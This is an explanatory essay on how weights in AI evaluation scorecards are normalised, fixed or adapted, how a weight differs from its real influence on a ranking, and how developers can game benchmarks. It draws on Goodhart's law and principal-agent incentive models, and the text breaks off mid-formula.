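# Fixed and Adaptive Weights in AI Evaluation Scorecards, and Their Resistance to Gaming

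## What a scorecard is and what it means to game one

An AI scorecard is a set of metrics that a stated rule combines into one score or grade for an AI system. A metric is a number that measures one aspect of the system, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the number of people who use it each week. Statisticians have long built such composites for countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a 2006 review that counted more than 160 of them, on subjects such as competitiveness and sustainable development. Composites appeal because the public can read one figure more easily than a long list, but the OECD warns that one figure can disguise a serious failing in some dimension.

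Take an invented scorecard with three metrics: a capability benchmark (a standard test of what a system can do, in per cent correct), a safety evaluation (the percentage of harmful requests that the system declines) and a usage figure (weekly users, in millions). The publisher computes

S = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + w3·z3

Here z1, z2 and z3 are a system's three results on a common scale, and w1, w2 and w3 are the weights, which add up to 1. A weight is the number by which the publisher multiplies a metric, and is unrelated to the "weights" inside a neural network.

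### Normalisation and weights

Without a common scale the sum would be meaningless, since a system with 60 million users would score 60 points or 60,000,000 depending on the unit. Normalisation puts the measures on a common scale. One widely used method, the z-score, takes each result, subtracts the average of all the systems compared, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from that average. Suppose the systems average 70 per cent on capability (standard deviation 10), 80 per cent on safety (standard deviation 4) and 40 million users (standard deviation 20 million). Two systems then compare as follows, with the weights in the order capability, safety, usage.

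| | Capability | Safety | Usage | Total at 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | Total at 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85% → +1.5 | 76% → −1.0 | 60m → +1.0 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| System B | 75% → +0.5 | 86% → +1.5 | 30m → −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

System A's first total, for instance, is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.90. A wins comfortably under the first set of weights and B does under the second, although neither system has changed. If the publisher moves weight from capability to safety, B overtakes A when the safety weight reaches about 0.31.

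The weights also determine how much a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another. With weights of 0.6 on capability and 0.2 on safety, one standard deviation of capability makes up for three of safety, so a system that gains 10 points on the benchmark can lose 12 on the safety evaluation and keep the same total. With weights of 0.3 and 0.5, the same gain covers a loss of only 2.4 points. Offsetting a bad result on one metric with a good result on another is called compensation, and any weighted sum allows it.

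Min–max normalisation, one alternative to z-scores, subtracts the lowest result and divides by the range, so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. The OECD notes that extreme results count for more under z-scores, and that min–max can exaggerate the effect of a metric on which all scores fall within a small interval. AI test scores are often this close together. In *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the capability scores of ten models range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while their composite safety scores range from 0.428 to 0.775. Min–max would stretch both ranges to run from 0 to 1.

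Min–max scaling also makes a model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) takes the minimum and maximum from the models it ranks, so a new model that set a record on one test would lower the others' scores on it. A fixed scale avoids this. The main index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes a test that produces an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and freezes the result when it adds a model to the index. A rating of 1,500, for example, becomes 0.5.

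Version 5.0.1 of the same index combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and its published weights give each category 25 per cent. Raschka reports that the French model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories and 26.0 overall. No category covers safety or usage. Artificial Analysis also has indexes for particular professions, in which it weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. In finance and accounting, work with tools over many steps counts for 30 per cent and business knowledge for 25, according to the firm's *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

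Weights are "essentially value judgements", in the OECD's words, whichever method produces them, and equal weights are a judgement too. Some evaluators therefore refuse to combine scores into a single number. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes a safety scorecard that gives a table of safety rates for different ways of deploying a model. It omits a composite score on the ground that no single number is yet a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a system. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) likewise recommends using many metrics and advises against combining them into one. But without a composite, a buyer who must pick one system has to weigh capability against safety themselves, usually without writing the weights down.

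### Ways of setting the weights

Fixed weights are weights that the publisher announces in advance and does not change in response to later scores. A minimum weight is a fixed lower bound on one metric's weight. The publisher of the invented scorecard might promise never to let safety's weight fall below 0.3, but remain free to adjust the rest. A pass/fail threshold applies to the result on a metric, not to its weight. If the publisher required 80 per cent on the safety evaluation, System A would fail under any weights.

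Adaptive weights change over time. A formula can compute them from the data, for example by cutting the weight of a saturated test, one on which most leading systems score near the top. People can also revise them by judgement. Replacing a test is the most drastic revision, because it sets the old test's weight to zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it regularly updates the tests and methods behind its index to keep it useful; a minor update in August 2026 left the rankings largely unchanged.

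Publishers can also keep developers from knowing exactly how they will be scored. With hidden weights, the publisher chooses the weights but doesn't disclose them. With randomised weights, the publisher picks the weights or the tests at random after developers have acted. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists secrecy and randomisation among the remedies for manipulation, and adds that secrecy makes a metric seem less fair.

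### Who publishes scores and who acts on them

University groups, testing firms, cloud vendors and governments all publish evaluations of AI systems. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). These measures are close to the three metrics of the invented scorecard, but the center reported them side by side without adding them into a total. NIST measured the adoption of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by counting downloads. A month after release, it had a tenth as many as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

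Buyers are the most obvious readers of a scorecard. Microsoft gives customers of its model catalogue separate rankings for quality, safety, speed and cost. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced the safety ranking and a chart that plots quality against safety. The trade press expected the safety ranking to influence which models customers buy through Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*.

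*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes who else reads benchmark scores. Investors use them partly to decide where to put their money, which makes a high score worth more to the next developer. Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they depend on public signals, including scores. Journalists report on changes in the scores. Developers watch all of this and adjust what they train. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach the top of a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025).

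### Gaming and its neighbours

Gaming means raising a metric without a matching gain in what the metric stands for. Suppose System B's capability result rises from 75 to 85 per cent while the field's average stays the same. With the first set of weights, its total rises from 0.50 to 1.10, overtaking System A, whether or not System B has become more capable.

The developer may have made the system better, in which case users will notice the improvement on new problems of the same kind. Or the developer may have trained it on the test questions themselves, so that it reproduces answers it could not work out. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a subtler variant, in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test items, with much the same effect as memorisation. Developers are thought to do this for the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. The other two metrics can also be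 gamed. A developer could train a model to decline the exact phrasings in the safety evaluation but still answer paraphrases of them, or could inflate the user count by bundling the system with a product that people already own.

Overfitting can produce the same ten points by accident. Test questions circulate on public web pages, and a developer who gathers training text from the web may collect them without knowing. Selective reporting can raise a score without any change to the system. The developer tests many versions and publishes the best result, or publishes only the benchmarks on which the system did well. New questions expose memorised answers, whether or not the memorisation was deliberate. The remedy for selective reporting is a rule that developers disclose every run.

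It is hard to tell from scores alone how much gaming occurs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a common capability scale to results from many tests, separated the benchmarks that developers had probably optimised for from the rest and estimated each model's capability from both groups. Estimates from the first group were only 0.12 units higher, or two to three months of progress at the pace measured in the paper. Random splits produced differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting. This is reassuring about broad averages, but less so about any one test or a scorecard with three metrics, where few other scores offset an inflated one.

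### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. That year the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) makes the point that matters for scorecards, which is that the original regularity may be genuine but depends on the institutions in force when people collected the data.

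Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than the original, since Goodhart said only that regularities tend to collapse.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell came to a similar view in the 1970s, from studying how governments evaluate their programmes. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell thus adds to Goodhart the point that the activity suffers along with the measurement. In one of his cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught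 the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators where teachers aimed at general competence.

Gaming is only one route to such a breakdown. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several, and Thomas and Uminsky summarise the four main ones. First, a metric may match the goal only imperfectly, so that selecting on it also selects for the mismatch. Second, the relationship may change at extreme values. Third, the metric may be correlated with the goal without causing it. The fourth case is the only one in which an adversary exploits the metric on purpose. The first requires no misconduct. Height is correlated with skill at basketball, for example, but Manheim points out that among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest.

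### Goal-tracking and the dispute over locks

Goal-tracking is how closely changes in the score follow changes in what the evaluator cares about. It can weaken even when the test's questions stay the same. Suppose that when the capability benchmark first appears, systems that score 10 points higher also complete 8 more of every 100 tasks that users give them. Two years later, after developers have trained towards the test, systems that score 10 points higher complete only 2 more.

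*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models this formally. Each system has a hidden quality, and its score is a signal of that quality, which contamination or deliberate optimisation can bias. The signal's precision depends on the benchmark's validity at the time, so a fixed benchmark's scores become less informative if its validity declines. A score can also track its goal poorly without any gaming, because its weights are wrong for the people who rely on it. Dave and colleagues build such a mismatch into a simulated market patterned on the benchmarks of 2023, where tests give reasoning and coding more weight than consumers' needs justify.

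People who want to lock weights and people who want to adapt them are worried about different failures. If the publisher can lower the safety weight, System A's developer has a strong incentive to press for it. Moving the weight from 0.5 back to 0.2 and giving the difference to capability would turn System A's clear loss into a clear win without any improvement to the system. Publishers can't always resist this pressure easily, because some of them take money from the companies they evaluate, a conflict of interest that Dave and colleagues note. Locking the weights prevents such a change, and developers can also expect their investment in safety to still count next year.

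A fixed weight also stays in place after its metric stops being useful. If every developer has trained on the safety evaluation's prompts, a guaranteed weight of 0.5 means that half the score depends on rehearsed refusals. AI tests become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as outpaced by the progress they were built to measure. A publisher who keeps the weights adjustable can drop a metric that no longer works, but can also reduce the weight of a working metric that has become inconvenient. The two decisions may look identical from outside, because the publisher would call the test out of date in both cases and a developer with a poor safety result would welcome either.

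## Why a metric's weight differs from its real influence

A metric with a weight of 0.5 rarely decides half of the result, though arguments about locking or adapting weights tend to assume it does. The weight sets how much a system's total score rises for each unit gained on the metric. A metric's real influence is the share of the differences in total score that it accounts for. That share depends on the weight, on how widely the systems differ on the metric, and on whether other metrics in the scorecard rank them the same way. Real influence can therefore change over the years even if the publisher keeps every weight constant.

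### A formula for real influence

In the notation of the invented scorecard,

real influence of metric i = Cov(wi·zi, S) / Var(S)

Var(S) is the variance of the total scores, the square of their standard deviation, and measures how much the systems' totals differ. Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the metric's weighted contribution rises and falls with the total. Since S is the sum of the contributions, the covariances add up to Var(S) and the influences add up to 1. Written out, the covariance has two parts:

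Cov(wi·zi, S) = wi²·σi² + the sum over all other metrics j of wi·wj·σi·σj·ρij

Here σ is a metric's standard deviation, and ρij is the correlation between metrics i and j, which ranges from −1 to 1. The squared term comes from the metric's own spread, and the other terms come from its correlation with the other metrics.

If the three metrics of the invented scorecard are uncorrelated and standardised, so that each σ equals 1, their real influence is proportional to the squares of their weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on capability, safety and usage, the squares are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, so capability has 82 per cent of the influence and safety and usage have 9 per cent each. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, safety has 66 per cent. Part of the gap between weight and influence arises because variance squares each contribution, which favours the larger ones. But whenever metrics are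 independent and have equal spreads, the heaviest one separates the systems more than its weight suggests.

The psychometricians Stanley and Wang introduced this measure in 1968 under the name "effective weights". Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, object that it can be negative and so is not a true share of the variance. An AI scorecard could easily produce a negative value. If capability has a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, and the two correlate at −0.5, capability's influence is 108 per cent and safety's is −8 per cent. The negative figure reflects a pattern among the existing systems, where the safer ones tend to rank lower. A developer who improves only safety still gains points, because the gain from a single change depends on the metric's weight, which is positive.

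The three statisticians prefer a measure they call the main effect, the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if the metric were held fixed. It is never negative, and it also works when the relationship between metric and total is curved. When the relationship is a straight line, the main effect equals the square of their correlation. But main effects can add up to more than 100 per cent when metrics are correlated, so the covariance formula is more convenient for dividing up a total.

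### Correlated metrics

If three tests have equal weights and equal spreads, the weights cancel out of the calculation of each test's influence. Suppose Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.96, and Test 3 is independent of both. Tests 1 and 2 each contribute 1 + 0.96 = 1.96 to the variance, and Test 3 contributes 1, for a total of 4.92. The correlated pair therefore has 3.92/4.92, or about 80 per cent, of the real influence, and Test 3 has about 20 per cent, although their weights are 67 and 33 per cent.

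The Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, counts BBH and MMLU-Pro as separate tests with equal weight in its composite score. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in 14 academic subjects. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between scores on the two tests across 4,576 models. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of seven subgroups.

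Overlap also arises without anyone choosing it. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) describes OpenVLM, a leaderboard for models that read images, which averages eight tests by default. One of the eight, MMStar, took 345 of its 1,500 questions from another, MathVista. One question about a timetable appears in both with the same four choices, so a model that gets it right scores twice. Repeat measurements have a similar effect. When Lin and Lin added Artificial Analysis' own results on thirteen benchmarks to a table of developers' results, those benchmarks' share of the total weight rose from 34 to 44 per cent under equal weighting.

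Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who rates staff equally on publications, teaching and administration, each on a standardised scale. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, the main effect of teaching is 0.66 and that of publications is 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research, even though the formula weights them equally.

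Publishers can delete one of the overlapping tests or cut the weight of both, as some weighting formulas do automatically, but either change has a drawback if developers are gaming the score. Sha and Zhao warn that two tests may measure different abilities that merely happen to improve together in current models. A developer who trained on the questions of only one test would break that correlation. A model that scored far better on MMLU-Pro than its BBH result predicts would look suspicious, but a publisher who had dropped BBH as redundant could not make the comparison.

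### Saturated metrics and moving scales

Suppose a publisher averages the raw percentages from three independent tests, with equal weights. The systems' results have a standard deviation of 15 points on two of the tests, but only 2 points on the third, which is saturated. The variances are therefore 225, 225 and 4, so the saturated test has 4/454, or 0.9 per cent, of the real influence, although it carries a third of the weight. Publishers who retire saturated benchmarks often remove tests that had already stopped affecting the ranking.

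The ten models in *EvalSafetyGap* would produce a similar result because their capability scores lay much closer together than their safety scores. If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated and spread across their ranges in the same way, capability would have about 3 per cent of the real influence on a plain average of the two.

Dividing each test's results by their standard deviation restores the saturated test's influence to a full third, but it also magnifies the noise. Suppose the test has 400 questions and the systems answer about 90 per cent of them correctly. Luck in the choice of questions then typically moves a result by about 1.5 points, so noise makes up 2.25 of the test's variance of 4. This noise accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the variance in total score in the raw average, but 19 per cent after standardisation. A lucky 1.5 points on the saturated test then counts as much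 as a real gain of 11 points on either of the other tests.

Lin and Lin measured how unreliable such small gaps are. They took saved answers to three mathematics competitions and split each model's repeated attempts into two halves. They then picked pairs of models that, in one half, both scored at least 95 per cent and differed by a single correct answer. In the other half, 24 of the 32 orderings held and eight reversed.

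The choice of scale also affects what a promise of fixed weights means. Under the invented scorecard's first set of weights, a gain of 10 points in capability offset a loss of 12 in safety. Suppose that a year later every developer has trained for the safety evaluation and its standard deviation has shrunk from 4 points to 1. If the publisher recomputes the scale from the new results, 10 points of capability offset only 3 of safety. Each safety point then counts four times as much as before, although the announced weight is still 0.2. If the publisher instead keeps last year's scale, 10 points of capability still offset 12 of safety, but safety's real influence falls from 9 per cent to 0.6 per cent (again assuming that the metrics are uncorrelated).

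When the spread of scores changes, a publisher who leaves the weights alone can keep the value of a point steady or the metric's influence roughly steady, but not both. Recomputing the scale at each release makes the weights adaptive in effect, even if the publisher calls them fixed. Paruolo and colleagues describe the same choice for country indices. Fixed upper and lower bounds keep scores comparable between editions but leave the variances unequal, while standardisation equalises the variances but undermines comparability between editions if the means and variances shift.

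The benchmark in Liu and Ren's *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) has this problem. It tests whether a language model changes its manner when a user asks for its own view instead of expert opinion. The core of the composite gives 20 per cent of the weight to first-person wording, 50 per cent to the density of committed claims and 30 per cent to how much the answer changes in meaning. Liu and Ren scaled the third metric by a ceiling computed from the eight models they tested, which they call a design flaw. Applying the covariance formula to their published results gives real influences of about 34, 59 and 7 per cent. The third metric hardly separates the models, because after scaling they all score between 0.80 and 1.00 on it.

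Converting scores to ranks is a stronger form of rescaling. The mean win rate, which the evaluation suite HELM first used to combine tests with different units, replaces a model's score on each test with the share of rivals it beats there. A lead of a tenth of a point can count as much as a lead of thirty points. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) acknowledges that the result also depends on which rivals are in the table, but finds the mean win rate much harder to manipulate than a plain average. Large gains on a few tasks can change the order under an average, whereas a developer who wants a better win rate has to overtake competitors on many tasks.

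### Stated and actual importance in older indices

Paruolo and colleagues checked six published composites and found that stated weights and main effects hardly ever matched. In the 2008 world university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students, the main measure of teaching, had a weight of 20 per cent. Its main effect was 9 per cent, after the main effects of the ranking's six indicators were scaled to add up to 100 per cent. Surveys of academics and employers together had half of the weight and about 61 per cent of the influence.

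The 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries, gave a third of the weight to life expectancy and a ninth to school enrolment. The two had about equal influence because all four indicators in the index are strongly correlated and rank countries in much the same order. One paper describes the weights in this case as "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators each had a weight of two sevenths. Holding one group constant would have cut the variance of the index by about two thirds, while holding the other constant would have cut it by less than a tenth, because some of the groups are negatively correlated.

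A publisher cannot always find usable weights by working backwards from the influence it wants each metric to have. When this calculation was done for five of the indices, treating the relationships as straight lines, four of them required at least one negative weight, which would penalise a country or university for doing better. No set of ordinary weights could therefore have produced the importance that these four publishers had announced. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a usable solution, with 41 per cent on one of the two supposedly equal groups and 16 per cent on the other.

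A metric's weight can match its real influence. The 2010 Human Development Index gave equal weights to health, education and income, and their main effects were nearly equal too. The three had similar variances and similar correlations with one another, and under those conditions equal weights give equal influence.

### How many things a set of tests measures

Sha and Zhao propose a single number for the overlap in a whole set of tests, which they call effective dimensionality. One first re-expresses the results as a set of uncorrelated axes, a standard technique known as principal component analysis. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the amounts of variance along the axes,

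ED = (λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

When all the variance lies on one axis, ED is 1 and every test ranks the models the same way. When K axes share the variance equally, ED is K. For the three equally spread tests, two of which correlate at 0.96, the variances along the axes are 1.96, 1 and 0.04, so ED is 9/4.84, or about 1.9. The three independent tests with standard deviations of 15, 15 and 2 points have an ED of about 2.0, so both scorecards effectively have two metrics instead of three.

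The Open LLM Leaderboard has six scores and an ED of 1.7. Some benchmarks have more scores but a lower ED. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects and an ED of 1.1, and its mathematics and physics results correlate at 0.99. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate software tools, has 20 categories and an ED of 1.5. Three of those categories contain simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript, and they rank models similarly. A publisher who weighted all 20 categories equally would give most of the weight to a few skills.

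ED depends on the models tested as well as on the tests. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard's models by total score and computed ED for 500 neighbouring models at a time, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The same six weights therefore distribute influence differently at the top of the leaderboard than just below it. Sha and Zhao suspect that ED rises at the top because leading developers train in more varied ways. ED also tends to overstate the number of separate abilities when computed from pass/fail results, so they treat it as a screening tool and an upper bound.

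To test how much the ranking depended on its weights, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests. The model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38 per cent of the draws, and 23 models led at least once. The leader changed in 12 per cent of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63 per cent when a draw could put nearly all the weight on one test. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. That is within the top tenth, but a buyer who needs a model for mathematics would learn little from its overall first place.

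Other rankings are much less sensitive to the choice of weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use tools in financial tasks, averages nine metrics equally. A language model grades six of them, so those six carry 67 per cent of the weight. When the researchers gave those six and the other three half the weight each, and when they replaced the average with a median, the ranking of 13 models barely changed and the top three stayed the same. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, never fell below 0.974. The two results are compatible. Among thousands of models, many are close to the top, so a small change of weights can swap the leader while leaving the overall order largely intact. With 13 models, the gaps are likely to be wider.

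Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of tests affected the ranking more than the choice of weights. When they ranked the models with every possible set of four of the six tests, agreement with the full ranking ranged from a τ of 0.764 to 0.943. Even removing MMLU-Pro, the most redundant test, changed the leader and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places. The contrast is less sharp than the conclusion suggests, because dropping a test is itself a large change of weights, which naturally affects the ranking more than a small one. Still, a publisher who locks the weights but can swap tests keeps most of the control over the ranking.

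### When tests pull in opposite directions

Negative correlations limit what any set of weights can achieve. Sha and Zhao prove this for two standardised tests with correlation ρ. Take any total that gives both a positive weight, and look at whichever test it tracks less well. The correlation between the total and that test can never exceed

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Equal weights reach this limit. Moving weight towards one test raises the total's correlation with that test and lowers its correlation with the other, so the weaker correlation is highest when the two are equal. For tests that correlate at 0.96, the limit is 0.99, and combining them loses almost nothing. For independent tests, it is 0.71. For tests that correlate at −0.64, it is only 0.42, so even the best compromise explains less than a fifth of the variance in either test.

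Sha and Zhao measured the correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, in a selection of 188 well-documented models. In the full set of 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5, and all the other pairs of tests were also positively correlated. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, so a table that mixes sizes hides the negative correlation among models of similar size. The mix of sizes does not explain everything, because the negative correlation in the selection persists after adjustment for size. The ceiling therefore applies to a particular group of models, and a buyer choosing among models of one size may face it even if the public table doesn't show it.

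If safety and capability correlated at −0.5 among the systems a scorecard compares, the ceiling would be 0.5. Changing the weights could not raise it, so the publisher would do better to report the two results separately or set a minimum standard for one of them.

### Missing scores

All of this assumes that every system has a result on every metric, but tables built from developers' own announcements are mostly empty. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, enough to fill about a tenth of the table. If the publisher averages whatever scores are available, a developer can change the weights applied to its own model by choosing which scores to report.

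When safety has half of the weight, System A totals 0.15 and loses to System B, which totals 0.80. If A's developer withholds the poor safety result and the publisher rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, capability gets a weight of 0.6 and usage 0.4. A's total becomes 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.30, so A beats B on a scorecard that officially gives half of its weight to safety. If the publisher instead fills the gap with the field's average, A totals 0.65, which is less than B's total but still more than A would get by disclosing the result. Withholding stops helping A only if the publisher fills the gap with a result at least as bad as the real one, such as the worst in the field.

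Weights that correct for overlap can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a table lists one test five times, as an original and four copies, and the publisher gives each listing a fifth of the test's proper weight. The test then counts at full weight for a model with results in all five listings, but at only a fifth of that weight for a model with a result only for the original.

Lin and Lin show that no set of fixed, positive weights can keep a test's relative weight the same for every model when only some models report a copy of it. For example, two models might have identical results, except that one also reports a copy of a test. Before the copy existed, the test had weight v and each model's other tests had total weight B. Afterwards, the original has weight a, the copy has weight b and the other tests have total weight B′. To keep the test's relative weight unchanged, a/B′ must equal v/B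 for the model without the copy, and (a + b)/B′ must equal v/B for the model with it. Both can hold only if b is zero, which means the publisher ignores the copy.

To fix this, they compute the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it reports. In trials, they added four copies of a test and counted how many places the 354 configurations moved in the ranking on average. With complete copies, the average was 1.9 places under equal weighting and 0.6 under one common set of weights that gave less to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When only a quarter of the models that had reported the original also had results for the copies, the common weights did slightly worse than equal ones, at 0.76 places against 0.68. Separate weights for each model reduced the average to 0.15 places and beat equal weighting in all 88 trials.

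Such a correction deals with copies but cannot recover a bad result that a developer has withheld. In another experiment, Lin and Lin hid three quarters of the scores of 30 older models. Hiding scores at random moved the models an average of 3.7 places from their positions in the full ranking. Hiding mainly low scores moved them 5.0 places on average and made the ranking worse at predicting results on other tests. Equal weights lost about as much predictive power as the common set of weights that corrects for overlap.

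They also deleted scores for the same 30 models to match the gaps in the developers' reports. The correlation between the ranking and results on other tests fell from 0.23 to 0.08, and the choice of weighting rule changed it by only about 0.001. A publisher who relies on developers' reports would therefore improve the ranking more by filling the gaps than by refining the weights. The surest way to fill them is to run every test on every system, but the publisher then has to pay for the computing.

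## How weights steer what developers work on

Real influence describes how weights sort existing systems, but weights also affect which systems developers build next. If safety's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the same safety gain earns a developer two and a half times as many points, so the developer may move engineers and computing power from capability to safety. This helps people only if those engineers make the system safer, rather than merely training it to score well on the safety evaluation. Economists studied this problem for decades before AI scorecards existed, mostly to work out how to pay employees.

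### Rewarding one task out of several

In a principal-agent model, a principal wants work done by an agent whom the principal cannot watch directly. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) has the agent divide effort among several tasks and the principal pay according to noisy measures of the results. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught one passing test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating.

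For a scorecard, the publisher is the principal, the developer is the agent, and the weights act as rates of pay. The comparison is imperfect because the developer's reward comes from buyers and investors who read the score, not from the publisher. The publisher therefore decides how much a point of safety is worth relative to a point of capability, but has little control over how much money a point is worth.

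Suppose a publisher can measure capability perfectly but cannot measure reliability in everyday use at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for a unit of capability is

v = B1 − B2·d

B1 and B2 are the values of one more unit of work on capability and on reliability, and d is the amount of reliability work the developer gives up for each extra unit of capability work. If B1 and B2 are both 1 and d is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If d is 1, the best reward is zero, even though the capability test is perfectly accurate. If capability work makes reliability work easier, d is negative and the best reward is greater than B1.

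A metric's best weight therefore depends on work that the scorecard does not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all effort into speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed fee. This result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and doesn't mind which task it goes to. AI developers may likewise do some safety work even without a reward in their scores, since they have other reasons to, such as the risk of lawsuits and their staff's beliefs.

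An employer can encourage a neglected task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. A publisher whose weights must add up to 1 always does both at once, because raising one weight means lowering others. But if the neglected task has no metric, the publisher cannot lower every weight to imitate an employer who pays a fixed fee, and the nearest equivalent is to stop publishing a total score.

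### Distortion and noise

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is the mismatch between actions that raise the measure and actions that serve the goal. Risk is the part of the result that depends on luck. A test whose results depend very little on luck can still be badly distorted.

A distorted measure can halve the net benefit of developers' work, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a unit of work on capability and a unit of work on safety each add 1 to the goal, and that the cost of each kind of work is half the square of the amount. If the measure counts only capability, the best possible reward based on it achieves half of the attainable net benefit. If the measure also counts safety, but at half its proper weight, the share rises to 90 per cent. In general, if one arrow represents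 the effects of work on the goal and another represents its effects on the measure, the achievable share is the squared cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Distortion is easy to miss in a table of results. A test can correlate strongly with usefulness across past systems, but distortion depends on what a developer's next hour of work will change.

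Two distorted measures can correct each other. In the example, the equally weighted sum of a capability-only test and a safety-only test points in exactly the direction of the goal. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, proves a similar result for companies that rate employees on several measures. If every measure can be verified, a well-designed scorecard can align the interests of owners and employees perfectly. An AI scorecard can do the same only if its metrics cover all the work that matters.

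The best weight for a metric also depends on the other metrics in the total. Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) show in *Balancing Performance Measures* that a measure that responds more strongly to an agent's work should not always get more weight, even if it matches the goal perfectly. The publisher has to consider where the whole score steers developers and how much risk it imposes on them.

### A formula for the best weights

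Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to AI benchmarks. A designer announces a weight for each item, such as a test question. A developer then decides how much effort to put into each of several activities, such as training on more text, fine-tuning on worked examples, or reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives rewards for correct answers. The results are

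y = A·a + ε

Here, a lists the effort put into each activity, and y lists the results on the items. A is a table (a matrix) showing how many points a unit of each activity adds to each item. ε is luck, including the random order in which a model sees its training data. Effort costs ½·aᵀ·C·a, where C is a table of costs and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Each further unit of an activity costs more than the one before.

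The published score is vᵀ·y, the sum of the results multiplied by their weights v. The developer maximises

vᵀ·A·a − ½·aᵀ·C·a − (r/2)·vᵀ·Σ·v

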